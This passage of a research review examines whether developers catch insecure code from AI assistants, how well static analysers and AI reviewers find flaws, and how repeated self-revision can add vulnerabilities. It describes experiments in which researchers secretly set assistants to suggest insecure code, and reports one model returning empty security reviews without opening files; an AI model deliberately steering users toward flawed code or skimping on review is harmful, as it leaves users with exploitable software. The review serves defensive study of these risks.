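Perry and colleagues found worse security results than Sandoval and colleagues did, despite using a more powerful version of Codex, so differences between the models don't explain the first disagreement.

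The programming language looks like a better explanation, because the only task on which Codex users did not do worse was in C, and the two reassuring early studies used only C. But Codex often produced JavaScript for that task, and nobody pasted its output directly. In the shopping list experiment, about a third of the assisted students' code came from Codex's suggestions, so its result may agree with the C task's for a different reason.

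The choice of flaws is the better-supported explanation because it changed the result within a single experiment. If Jost and colleagues had looked only at password storage, they would probably have reported that Gemini improves security, but they would have found no effect if they had looked only at cross-site request forgery.

Asking people to write secure code changes results a great deal, but it can't explain why the early studies disagree. The participants with the worst results knew their tasks concerned security, and those in the Copilot study had instructions to write secure code. Such instructions matter more for applying the results to ordinary work, where people often get none. Experiments that always mention security may show users at their most careful.

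Chance may explain much of the apparent conflict between experiments. With 33 people in one group and 14 in the other, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference on a single task only if the true difference is at least about 45 percentage points. A smaller effect will often fail to reach significance, and when it does reach it, the estimated effect will tend to be too large. The same modest effect can therefore lead to a finding of harm in one experiment and no significant difference in another.

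The evidence suggests that these assistants helped with some well-known flaws, did little about others, and sometimes led people into mistakes they would not have made alone. Harm was most likely with Codex, but later studies used different tasks, so they can't show how much of any drop in harm came from better models.

All of these assistants are old by current standards. The two Codex models date from 2022 or earlier, and Yardim and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and 2024. People also use assistants differently now. Andročec notes that coding agents deliver complete applications, often without anyone reading the lines that matter for security. People in the older studies accepted, edited and combined pieces of code, which probably gave them more chances to notice a problem.

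### Fewer flaws, but not because users caught them

An assistant can make the finished code more secure even if its users never notice a flaw. Suppose it writes flawed code in a share *a* of cases, and users detect and correct a share *d* of those flaws. If users add no flaws of their own, the share of finished programs with a flaw is

a × (1 − d)

In the Gemini experiment, 19% of the people with AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40% of those without. This doesn't show how often users caught insecure code from Gemini. The result would be the same if Gemini wrote insecure storage in 19% of cases and no user noticed, or if it did so in 38% of cases and users corrected half.

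The reverse can happen too. If an assistant makes twice as many mistakes as its users would alone, and they catch 40% of them, the finished code is worse than before, even though the users are fairly good at catching mistakes. Comparing finished programs therefore can't show how much of a difference in security comes from the assistant's code and how much from the users' checking.

Developers seem to have missed many of the flaws in their own code. Jost and colleagues asked them to rate the security of their solutions on a seven-point scale, and the average ratings were 5.2 without AI, 5.4 with free Gemini and 5.5 with paid Gemini. Yet a typical solution had about three of the five flaws. Only four people mentioned doing anything about cross-site request forgery.

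People who distrusted the assistant didn't necessarily check its code either. In the laboratory study by Yardim and colleagues, 14 of the 21 students said they did not trust AI suggestions about security, but only two checked every piece of code before using it. One of those two, the student who had asked for a random salt, still ended up with a single round of SHA-256, which is too fast for storing passwords.

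Sandoval and colleagues came closer to observing detection because they recorded which suggestions each student saw. They used these records to trace one severe bug. The program should copy an item's name when it adds the item to the shopping list, but the flawed code stores only the location of the original name. If another part of the program later frees that memory for reuse, the list refers to data that may have changed, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

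At least 24 of the 29 students with Codex had this bug in their final code. For 17 of the 24, it had first appeared in a suggestion from Codex. The 24 students accepted 53 of the 230 suggestions that contained it. The 77% they passed over is not a detection rate, because students ignore suggestions for many reasons, such as wanting to write something else. The figure also covers only students who still had the bug in their final code.

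The comparison with unassisted work is less relevant to users who can't program. Everyone in these experiments could write at least some code alone, but without an assistant, a person who can't program would have no program or would have to pay someone to write it. For that person, an assistant that makes fewer mistakes than the average freelancer may be the safer choice, though any flaw it introduces will probably remain unless another person or a tool finds it.

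## Do developers notice when an assistant gives them insecure code?

Developers mostly don't notice when an assistant gives them insecure code. Professional developers who asked an assistant for code and received insecure suggestions left 70% to 90% of them in their programs, depending on the flaw. In another experiment, about a third of the people who were warned that a suggestion was insecure accepted it anyway. Neither figure directly measures how often people detect flaws, because someone can notice a flaw and still accept the code. The studies are also small, and what individual developers did is often more informative than the percentages.

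### What developers did with insecure suggestions

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Lee et al., 2023) tested 30 professional developers from three companies. They had ten years of programming experience on average, and 12 of them worked in cybersecurity. Each wrote three short pieces of Python code: one to encrypt users' social security numbers, one to look up students in a database, and one to find a website's internet address by running a system command.

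Ten developers had an assistant that wrote code from a request in English, ten had one that completed lines as they typed, and ten had neither. The researchers set up both assistants to suggest insecure code for the study's tasks. They didn't tell the developers this, or that the study was about security. They checked the developers' code for four flaws, including command injection, in which text from a user runs as a command on the server.

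| Flaw in the final code | Code written on request | Line completion | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| ECB mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

The numbers in brackets are the cases in which the flaw came from the assistant's suggestion. One developer without an assistant didn't finish the encryption task.

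The ten developers who could request code each had four chances to accept an insecure suggestion, and together they accepted 33 of the 40. Most typed a short request, skimmed the logic of the answer and submitted the code once its output looked right. Four of them were not confident that they understood the code.

With ten people in a group, these rates are very rough. A result of seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The table also shows how people respond to a bad suggestion, not how often an ordinary assistant makes one.

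The developers without an assistant had fewer flaws in their code in two of the three tasks, but not because they were better at noticing them. Nine of the ten wrote code open to SQL injection, and the other said they had avoided it by accident while changing the code several times to remove errors. Eight avoided command injection because they left a Python setting at its default, which is safe. Several avoided ECB because they copied a secure example from a web page or followed the library's documentation, which recommends a different mode.

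#### The seven suggestions that developers didn't accept

Three developers account for all seven. The first replaced ECB with a secure mode but kept the fixed key. This developer also did the system command task without the assistant, after realising during an earlier task that seeing its answer made it hard to think of any other. The second rewrote the database query to prevent SQL injection and filtered the text that went into the system command. The third rejected three suggestions because they were unsure whether the assistant was reliable, but would have been happy to use its code if they had known it worked.

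Developers seem to have recognised and repaired a weakness in the suggested code in only three of the 40 cases. Even three is generous, because the second developer's filter, which Oh and colleagues counted as secure, would still let an attacker inject commands. It blocks the characters | and % but not the semicolon, which also separates commands.

The same developer also tried to replace the fixed key with a random one, but ran into errors, ran short of time and went back to the assistant's version. The developer noticed this flaw and left it in, but it would look the same in a count of accepted suggestions as a flaw nobody noticed. The attempted replacement was also weak because it derived the key from the current time, which an attacker can guess.

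#### Security specialists

Four cybersecurity specialists worked with each of the two assistants. None of these eight used a secure key, compared with two of the 12 other developers who had an assistant. One specialist started with CBC, a mode without ECB's repetition problem, then got an error unrelated to the mode. While trying to clear the error, the specialist accepted the assistant's suggestion to use ECB, which is less secure.

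When the researchers asked about the flaws afterwards, most of the specialists already knew of them, though many were unfamiliar with good practice in cryptography. At least part of the problem was that they weren't looking for flaws. They said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time they had, and one said, "I don't have time to ensure the secure coding."

### Finding a flaw in a quiz

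That explanation doesn't apply to an online survey by the same researchers, in which 238 participants each had to point to the vulnerable lines in two short pieces of code. One piece had a flaw in how it handled a key, and the other had a flaw in its AES encryption. Most participants were computer science students, though 83% had worked as paid programmers.

Only 41% found the first flaw and 18% the second, although more than 80% said they had some experience in computer security. Twenty people, or 8%, found both, close to the 18 we would expect if finding one flaw were unrelated to finding the other. The quiz therefore gives little sign of a general ability to spot insecure code, and those who found a flaw seem to have recognized that particular mistake. Self-reported security experience was only weakly related to quiz scores (a correlation of 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match).

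Participants knew from the question that the code had a flaw, which made the quiz easier than real work. But they also had to point to the line, which made it harder, since a person can sense that code is insecure without being able to do that.

The survey also found that people were fairly sceptical of assistants that write code on request. About 37% rarely or never trusted the code, while 12% often did. But of the 140 people who explained their distrust, 112 complained that the code was wrong or didn't do what they needed. Only three people in the survey gave security as a reason. This kind of distrust leads people to run the code to see whether it works, which doesn't reveal a subtle security flaw.

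Professionals describe themselves as more careful. In *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 software professionals with an average of almost 15 years in the industry and read 190 Reddit posts and comments. The professionals generally mistrusted the security of AI suggestions and said they checked them much as they would check code written by a person. The researchers did not observe these checks. Even professionals who do check this way may miss security flaws, since reviewers often miss them in code written by people.

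### When developers have a warning

In some experiments, researchers tell people about the problem and watch how they respond. *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) asked 76 freelance developers to write password-storage code. In three of the four conditions, the developers had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest MD5. The researchers tested three aids: prompts about security, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and published OWASP and NIST guidelines on password storage.

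The aids made the developers more aware of security, but 32% of those notified that the AI's recommendation was insecure still accepted a weak suggestion. They believed it was secure and were often confident in their choice.

The people who accepted a weak suggestion had a notice pointing out the flaw, so they only had to decide whether to believe it. That is hard for a developer who doesn't know why a fast hash is bad for passwords. The 68% who didn't accept a weak suggestion had the same notice, so we can't count them as having detected the flaw themselves.

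The 32% could also represent only six people, if the four conditions were equal in size and the figure describes one group of 19 developers. The true rate could then be between about 13% and 57%. If the notified developers came from all three groups with the assistant, the range would be narrower, roughly 20% to 45%.

Outside experiments, users are more likely to get a passing remark about security than a warning. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) studied real conversations between developers and ChatGPT. In 69 of them, ChatGPT mentioned security without being directly asked, and in 14 of those (20%) the user asked more about it. In one conversation, ChatGPT pointed out that prepared statements, a safe way to write database queries, prevent SQL injection, and the user asked for the code to be rewritten that way.

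The other 55 users may have followed the advice without replying. Many had little to follow, though, because 49 of the 69 mentions were broad, such as a closing reminder to keep privacy and security in mind. A reminder like that doesn't tell the user whether the code above it has a flaw.

### Confidence in insecure code

Mousavi and colleagues asked 44 professional developers whether they thought their finished code was secure. Each developer did two tasks in Java, one with Copilot and one without any AI. One task was the TLS connection described at the start of this report. The other used Google OAuth, which lets a program use somebody's Google data with their permission but without their password. The developers had to write the part of a desktop program that obtains this permission, so that the program could count a user's unread Gmail messages.

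Of the 22 developers with Copilot, 20 produced working OAuth code, in 23 minutes on average. Only 10 of the 22 without it did, and they took 62 minutes on average. But none of the solutions to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. After each task, the developers rated their agreement with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely".

| Task | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
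|---|---|---|---|
| TLS with Copilot | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| TLS without Copilot | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| OAuth with Copilot | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| OAuth without Copilot | 14 | 3 | 5 |

The researchers found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on the ratings. Across both tasks, participants agreed in 31 of the 44 ratings both for work with Copilot and for work without it. They disagreed in three ratings for work with Copilot and eight for work without it, which is only weak evidence that Copilot hid problems from its users.

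Another possible explanation for the OAuth ratings is that some developers without Copilot denied solving the task securely because they hadn't solved it at all. More than half of the developers without Copilot had code that didn't fully work. Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant were more confident in their code, but here most developers were confident with or without one.

Developers' confidence that they understood the code was also a poor guide to whether it was secure. The developers Oh and colleagues tested felt most confident about the database task, because many of them wrote such queries at work. Yet 26 of the 30 left their code open to SQL injection, the most common flaw in the study.

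### How strict was the standard?

Mousavi and colleagues counted a solution as fully secure only if it avoided every relevant mistake on a list based on earlier research. Three of these mistakes occurred on the TLS task, and the result depends heavily on which of them we count.

| What a secure TLS solution has to do | Passed with Copilot (of 22) | Passed without (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Reject certificates from unrecognised authorities | 21 | 20 |
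| Also specify a current version of TLS | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| Also verify the hostname | 0 | 0 |

Nearly everyone's code met the first standard, so most of the developers who called their code secure were right by that measure. The standard was easier to meet because Java checks certificates by default and the researchers had already added their server's certificate to the list that Java trusts. None of the developers who called their code secure had met the full standard.

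The requirement to specify a version is the most debatable, because code that doesn't specify one is insecure only if the Java installation accepts an outdated version. But hostname verification matters in practice, as the attacks by Georgiev and colleagues showed.

On the OAuth task, every solution that the researchers analysed lacked the same three safeguards:

- a "state" value, which ties Google's reply to the user's own request and so prevents cross-site request forgery
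- PKCE, which proves that the program collecting the permission is the one that asked for it
- authentication of the service provider, here Google.

The developers also stored the program's secret, a kind of password that identifies it to Google, in the code or in an unencrypted file. This is a weakness, but it is hard to avoid in a desktop program because anyone who installs the program gets a copy of everything in it.

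If every solution lacks a particular safeguard, nobody can pass, however good the rest of the code is. Researchers also can't tell from the missing safeguard who overlooked it and who had never heard of it. Some developers may have checked their code carefully, but for fewer risks. The developers' confident ratings show that they didn't know about certain requirements, but not that they were careless.

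### Who asked the assistant about security?

Developers who can't judge the code themselves can still ask the assistant to check it, but few did. All 44 developers knew that the researchers would evaluate their code for security, yet only seven mentioned security in any request to Copilot, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description.

The other two raised security deliberately. One got the OAuth program working and then asked for a security review. Copilot's reply included advice to store credentials securely, but the developer finished the task without acting on it. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert on the TLS task. Copilot returned code with all three TLS flaws, including a setting that accepted any certificate, and remarked that this setting needed replacing before real use. The developer asked Copilot to double-check the security, and it corrected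 the certificate setting.

Mousavi and colleagues then tried something similar on the 38 conversations that were still available. They ended each one with a request to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices".

| Flaw | Result of the request |
|---|---|
| Outdated or unspecified TLS version | Corrected in 13 of 14 cases |
| Any certificate accepted | Corrected in the only case |
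| No hostname verification | Corrected in 42% of cases, with relevant advice in 45% of the rest |
| OAuth secret stored insecurely | Advice, but no correction |
| Access tokens stored unencrypted | Advice, but only weak remedies such as hidden files |
| The three safeguards missing from every OAuth solution | Neither corrected nor mentioned |

One more sentence would have removed many of the TLS flaws without requiring any expertise. However, about a third of the replies contained neither a correction nor advice on hostname verification. A developer who followed every recommendation on the OAuth task would still have had a program without the three safeguards, and might well have felt more confident about it.

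The researchers made these requests themselves, so the test measures what Copilot could do when asked, but not what users would have done with its answers. Users may not act on them, as with the developer who ignored the OAuth advice.

In *Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies* (2026), participants with more cybersecurity expertise used ChatGPT to check whether their code was secure more often than those with less, though the two groups used it in broadly similar ways. If this holds more widely, people with the least security expertise are the least likely to make this check, even though they would gain the most from it.

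### Two developers who caught a problem

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers with one to five years of experience, then watched 14 of them work with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose whether to add a feature, start a new project or fix a bug, and one did all three. The instructions didn't mention security, but each participant had just talked about it in the interview.

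The paper says in most places that none of the 14 mentioned security in their first request, though one passage implies that two did. Two people, in quite different ways, caught a security problem that the instructions hadn't pointed out.

The first engineer had asked for code that lets users update their profiles. The code updated whichever profile matched the user ID in the request, when it should have used the identity of the logged-in user. The flaw was subtle because the code worked correctly for honest users, who would send their own IDs, but an attacker could send someone else's. The engineer saw the flaw immediately on reading the code and explained that "there is no check for that, so any user can update the profile." This engineer, with about two years' experience, was among the less experienced participants, and more senior ones had missed the flaw.

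The second engineer was fixing a function that mixed up users' files when several people uploaded at once. After fixing it, the engineer asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. The assistant raised denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a service with requests, and the engineer admitted not having thought of them.

That leaves one person in 14 who found a flaw by reading the code. Twelve of the others either didn't review it for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. One of the 12 said the result was good enough for a study but wouldn't have been in a real job. These numbers don't give a detection rate either, because the researchers planted no flaws in the assistant's answers and the participants worked on different programs. Even if they did, two out of 14 would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 2% to 43%.

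### Why developers might not notice

Bappy and colleagues argue that assistants move the work of security from writing code to reviewing it. A programmer who writes a database query has to decide how to include the user's text, and may think of an attack while doing so. When an assistant writes the query, that choice is already in the code the programmer first sees, so the programmer can only think about security later, when the program already works and there is pressure to move on.

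In the sessions, engineers who could describe security risks in an interview left them out of their requests to the assistant a few minutes later. Nobody did the same tasks without an assistant, so the sessions can't establish whether assistants cause this. Programmers also neglected security before AI, as did most of the students who received no security instruction in the password experiment described earlier.

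There is better evidence that people rely more on an assistant when it gives them a whole solution. Oh and colleagues found that insecure suggestions ended up in the final code in 33 of 40 possible cases when the assistant wrote code on request, but in only 13 of 40 when it completed lines. Most people with line completion searched the web first, and five of them pasted in code they found there, so the assistant made no suggestion. Others already had an example from a web page in mind and ignored the assistant's suggestions. The study therefore shows that the form of assistance matters, but not that people with line completion reviewed suggestions more critically.

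The second mechanism that Bappy and colleagues propose is trust that doesn't vary with risk. They suggest that developers give routine and security-critical code about the same scrutiny, partly because the assistant presents both in the same way. Their evidence is thin. They report trust ratings, mostly between 4 and 7 out of 10, but not separately for the two kinds of code. Some participants also said the opposite. One wouldn't let an AI debug a program, and several said they reviewed code more strictly if it was going into a real product. The claim fits what people did in the sessions better than what they said, but the study didn't compare how closely anyone read security-critical and routine code.

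It isn't clear whether developers with security experience trust AI-written code more or less than others do. In the survey by Oh and colleagues, people who reported security experience trusted it more, but Jost and colleagues summarise Perry's experiment as finding that people with security experience trusted it less. People who know about security may be more suspicious of the code, or more confident that they would spot a problem in it.

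Bappy and colleagues also blame the design of the tools, which invite users to request a function and then return code that performs it, without asking about security. Nobody in their study used a different design, so this too is only a suggestion. The experiment by Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini gives it some support, because prompts, warnings and guidelines raised awareness. But some participants saw the notice and still chose the weak code, so a better-designed screen would not have been enough for them.

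Bappy and colleagues suggest that assistants amplify a person's existing security knowledge, so the people who depend on them most are the least able to check their work. This would be bad for people who can't program, but the claim rests mainly on the two engineers who caught a problem. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, the cybersecurity specialists knew more than the other participants but did no better overall. Finding a flaw like a fixed key or a missing hostname check probably requires security knowledge, but these specialists also needed time and a reason to look.

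## Can tools or a second AI find what the user misses?

Tools and AI reviewers can find many of the flaws that users miss, but none has found them all in tests on real software. On real Java programs, automatic checkers reported between 38% and 66% of the known cryptographic mistakes. In a test at Airbnb, AI reviewers found between 18% and 71% of known vulnerabilities, depending on the model and the task. Telling a model to keep improving its own code can make the code less secure. Someone also has to run the check, understand the result and accept the right repair. Developers often reject warnings, sometimes for good reasons.

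### How a static analyser looks for ECB

A static analyser checks code against a set of rules without running it. Most of the scanners in the earlier sections work this way. One common rule forbids the encryption mode ECB.

A Java program chooses its cipher and mode by passing a short piece of text, such as "AES/ECB/PKCS5Padding", to a function called Cipher.getInstance. The analyser finds every call to this function and checks the text. Often the text is in a variable set elsewhere, so the better analysers trace back through every statement that could have set it, including those in other functions. If any of them supplies ECB, the analyser reports the line.

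An analyser misses an insecure cipher if it can't trace the cipher's name back to where it was set. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Detection of Java Cryptographic API Misuses*, give an example in which the name passes through another function before it reaches the cryptographic API call. Two of the six analysers they tested, SonarQube and FindSecBugs, missed it. Capitalisation can matter too. Java accepts cipher names in lower case, but Ami, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Why Crypto-detectors Fail*, found that the detector CryptoGuard recognised the outdated cipher DES only in capitals.

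Analysers can also report ECB where there isn't any. In some of the test programs Zhang and colleagues used, the code used a secure mode, but CryptoGuard and another detector, CogniCrypt, raised an alarm because they couldn't rule out ECB.

Even a correct match may not be a vulnerability, because the risk depends on what the data are for, and the analyser can't determine that from the call. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Precise Reporting of Cryptographic Misuses* that programmers use ECB as a building block for more secure modes, and that some standards, such as the one for PDF files, require it.

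### What static analysers catch and miss

An analyser's hit rate is the share of known mistakes that it reports, and its precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Zhang and colleagues measured both on 149 known mistakes in real programs and 129 in test programs that other researchers had written.

| Analyser | Hit rate, real programs | Precision, real programs | Hit rate, test programs | Precision, test programs |
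|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogniCrypt | 66% | 77% | 64% | 81% |
| Xanitizer | 62% | 85% | 60% | 83% |
| CryptoGuard | 49% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| FindSecBugs | 41% | 84% | 31% | 73% |
| SonarQube | 38% | 93% | 33% | 75% |

Two of the researchers had also helped build CryptoGuard, which had the best hit rate on the test programs but only the third best on real ones.

Unlike precision, a false alarm rate can only be calculated if the number of secure programs tested is known. In a third collection, which had 498 secure programs, the published percentages imply that CryptoGuard and CogniCrypt each raised a false alarm on about 27 (5%), all involving the choice of cipher. Xanitizer raised none and found every mistake in that collection, but it missed 38% of the mistakes in real programs, so a perfect benchmark score is weak evidence of how well an analyser will do elsewhere.

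Hit rates also depend on the type of mistake. In the real programs, the analysers caught 55% to 81% of the mistakes with hash functions, such as the use of MD5. Of the mistakes in how a program creates its encryption key, CogniCrypt caught 62%, Xanitizer 28%, and the other three 8% or less. Three of the test programs accepted certificates they should have rejected. FindSecBugs, SonarQube and Xanitizer caught all three, while CryptoGuard and CogniCrypt caught none.

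Developers of these tools have reported better results. *CryptoGuard* (2018) reports 98.61% precision on Apache projects. *CrySL* (2017), which describes the rule language behind CogniCrypt, reports hit rates of 86% and 100% for two kinds of check, but it counted any warning that matched the rule as correct, whether or not the rule made sense. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that the tools' developers had overlooked many false alarms in earlier checks. In one case, CryptoGuard flagged the name of a file format as a password written into the code. Chen, Liu and colleagues didn't estimate an overall false alarm rate, because nobody has a complete list of which warnings are wrong.

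Ami and colleagues instead looked for missed mistakes by inserting more than 20,000 variants of known misuses into real apps and running nine detectors on them. This exposed 19 undocumented faults in the detectors. Two popular tools missed DES even when its name, spelled normally, was in a variable on the line above the call.

#### Four analysers, four different answers

Different analysers often disagree about the same code. Andersson and Monperrus (2026), in *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go*, ran four of them on 328 open-source projects written in Go. Together the tools flagged 6,152 places in the code, but all four agreed on only 1.3% of them. They disagreed partly because no tool checks for every kind of mistake. Snyk Code covered four of the 14 kinds in the study, and Gopher covered 13.

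The tools disagreed even when they had a rule for the same mistake, such as using an ordinary random number generator where security requires an unpredictable one. Gosec reported 2,517 cases of this mistake, Snyk Code 17, CodeQL 14 and Gopher none. Gosec reports any call to the ordinary generator, even one that only shuffles a playlist. CodeQL reports a call only if it can trace the random number into a cryptographic function.

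Agreement between tools is a useful sign that a warning is real. Andersson and Monperrus checked five of the TLS warnings that all four tools gave, and all five were correct. They also checked five that only Gosec gave, and three were false alarms. These samples are tiny, and a user who acted only on unanimous warnings would ignore almost everything the tools found.

Newer analysers can have the same blind spots. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) tested its own analyser on 18 known mistakes. The analyser found 14 and raised no false alarms, though only two test cases were secure. It missed the other four because it recognised a fixed key or starting value only when it was written directly in the code.

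### Asking the same model to look again

A user without an analyser can ask the assistant to improve its own code. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) tested what happens when someone does this repeatedly. They started with ten C and Java programs in which analysers and experts had found no vulnerabilities. For each of four kinds of request, GPT-4o revised every program ten times in a row, with nobody correcting the code between rounds. This gave 400 revised versions.

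| Request in each round | Vulnerabilities found | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| "Make it better" | 67 | 14 |
| Improve its security | 38 | 7 |

Critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% within five rounds of revision. That increase must be measured from an early revision, because the original programs had no known flaws. Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities of any severity in the first rounds and 6.2 in the last three.

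The last row matters more for a user who wants a second look, because requests to improve security added about four vulnerabilities to each program over the ten rounds. GPT-4o sometimes replaced a standard library function with its own version, or added layers of encryption that didn't fit together properly. It is less surprising that new features bring new flaws, or that a model asked for speed removes a safety check, as GPT-4o did in one program.

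Every program in the experiment started out secure, so revision could add flaws but had none to remove. If the original code is insecure, a security review could remove more flaws than it adds.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with GPT-4o. After ten rounds, 43.7% of 96 series of revisions had more vulnerabilities than the original code. When the requests explicitly asked for stronger security, the share was 28.6%.

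The researchers also tried running a static analyser after each round and rejecting any revision that triggered a new warning. This didn't solve the problem, because a model can delete a check on users' input without adding anything that matches the analyser's rules. This kind of hidden damage occurred in 12.5% of series without the analyser and 20.8% with it. Even if both figures cover all 96 series, a gap that size would appear by chance about one time in eight, so the result is better evidence that the analyser failed to help than that it did harm. The researchers were also promoting their own method, which reduced the figure to 2.1%.

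Other experiments found that revision helps. For *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) gave five open models 1,404 programming tasks. After each answer, the model received a detector's findings and tried again. The share of secure answers rose from 70.7% to 79.4% over three rounds, mostly in the first. The same detector also scored the answers, so some of the gain may come from code that avoids its rules but is still insecure. The detector comes from the benchmark CyberSecEval and misses about a fifth of the flaws that people have labelled.

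The results probably differ because the models received different feedback. Datta and colleagues told the models what was wrong, while Shukla and colleagues gave them only a general request. *Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that repeated repair works best when the feedback is specific and the change is confined to one file. In whole projects, later rounds of repair often had to address side effects of earlier ones.

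A single general review can still help, as it did in Kabanov's study, though Copilot's reviews in the study by Mousavi and colleagues overlooked some flaws every time. Stopping after one review looks safer than asking for an open-ended series of improvements. But it isn't clear that revision is the best use of the extra computing. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of this research, found no study of revision for code quality that compared it with other methods, such as asking for several fresh answers and keeping the best, using the same amount of computing.

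### A separate AI reviewer

In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, an early AI code reviewer. It was a version of GPT-4 trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone. Shukla and colleagues note that this work was mainly about whether code functions correctly, not whether it is secure.

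More recently, in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python programs for 26 tasks prone to vulnerabilities. A separate model reviewed each program, and the model that wrote it then repaired it. The average number of warnings from two static analysers fell by 42%, from 1.34 to 0.78 per program. When the model also saw the analysers' warnings before the repair, the average fell by 57%.

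The improvement varied a lot. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the most secure first drafts, and an AI review alone reduced the warnings in its code by only 9%. Between 15% and 22% of repairs introduced a new type of warning. Surikov counted warnings, not confirmed flaws, and didn't test whether the repaired programs still worked.

#### A test on Airbnb's own vulnerabilities

Public benchmarks mostly use well-known kinds of flaw. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) instead used vulnerabilities from the code of their employer, Airbnb. Outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb's own engineers had found these flaws, and the company had since fixed them. The flaws had therefore got past whatever checks Airbnb made when the code was new.

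The researchers had three AI models review code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities and, as a separate task, search existing code that still contained vulnerabilities. They didn't tell the models which flaw to look for or whether there was one.

| Model | Found when reviewing the change | Found when searching existing code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 of 40 | 30 of 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 40 | 35 of 49 |
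| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 | 18 of 49 |

With so few cases, GPT-5.5's true detection rate when reviewing changes could be anywhere from about 38% to 67%. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each model's reports, including its own, had identified the flaw, and this may have biased the results in its favour.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri didn't measure false alarms. They knew only about vulnerabilities somebody had already reported, so an extra finding could have been a mistake or a real flaw that everyone had missed. When Sonnet 4.6 failed to find the known flaw in existing code, it usually reported several other problems that looked real.

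The instructions made a big difference. When reviewing changes, the models had instructions not to report doubtful problems, to avoid annoying programmers. When reviewing existing code, they had instructions to trace users' input through the program, along with examples of flaws that were common at Airbnb. Opus 4.7 returned an empty report on 12 of the 40 changes without opening any files. With the instructions for existing code, it looked at far more code and found about twice the share of vulnerabilities. Human reviewers in the experiments by Braz and colleagues also found more vulnerabilities when asked to look for security problems.

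In some misses, the model noticed the flawed code but didn't understand why it was dangerous. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both noticed code that skipped a permission check. Sonnet described it as an unusual way of writing the program, while GPT-5.5 recognised that anyone could use it to act on behalf of another user. But three times GPT-5.5 read a file with a well-known dangerous function call and reported nothing, while Sonnet caught this type of flaw reliably. Two different models may therefore catch more than the same model used twice.

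Weaker models can be much worse. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) compared several open-source models with Bandit, a static analyser for Python. Every model reported harmless code as vulnerable, and the paper calls their accuracy "disastrously low".

### How good are the strongest models?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on what the model could do.

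The review separates finding a vulnerability from exploiting it, which means building a working attack. On benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and its successor, Mythos 5, was modestly better. For finding vulnerabilities in source code, Epoch AI found no public benchmark that was still hard enough to tell the best models apart.

There is some evidence from real software that a second AI can help find missed flaws. Across 21 large organisations that used Mythos Preview, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so some of the increase may have come from more searching rather than the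 model's greater skill at finding flaws.

The result for cURL, the file transfer library whose confusing setting misled Amazon's programmers, was much less dramatic. Developers had already checked its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead developer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that older models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. It thinks Mythos Preview's main advances in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

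The model's skill at exploiting vulnerabilities helps explain the lower number of false alarms. If it can build a working attack, people can confirm that the vulnerability is real without relying on the model's judgment.

### Why do models that can find flaws still write them?

A model that is excellent at finding vulnerabilities can still write insecure code, partly because writing code and searching it for flaws are different tasks. When a user asks for a login page, the model's task is to produce one that works. Kabanov's and Airbnb's results both suggest that models have knowledge they don't apply unless instructed to.

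A model searching for vulnerabilities also gets more attempts than a model writing code, because someone who asks for code usually keeps the first version. If a model has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw each time it reads a program, and its attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of finding the flaw at least once in ten attempts.

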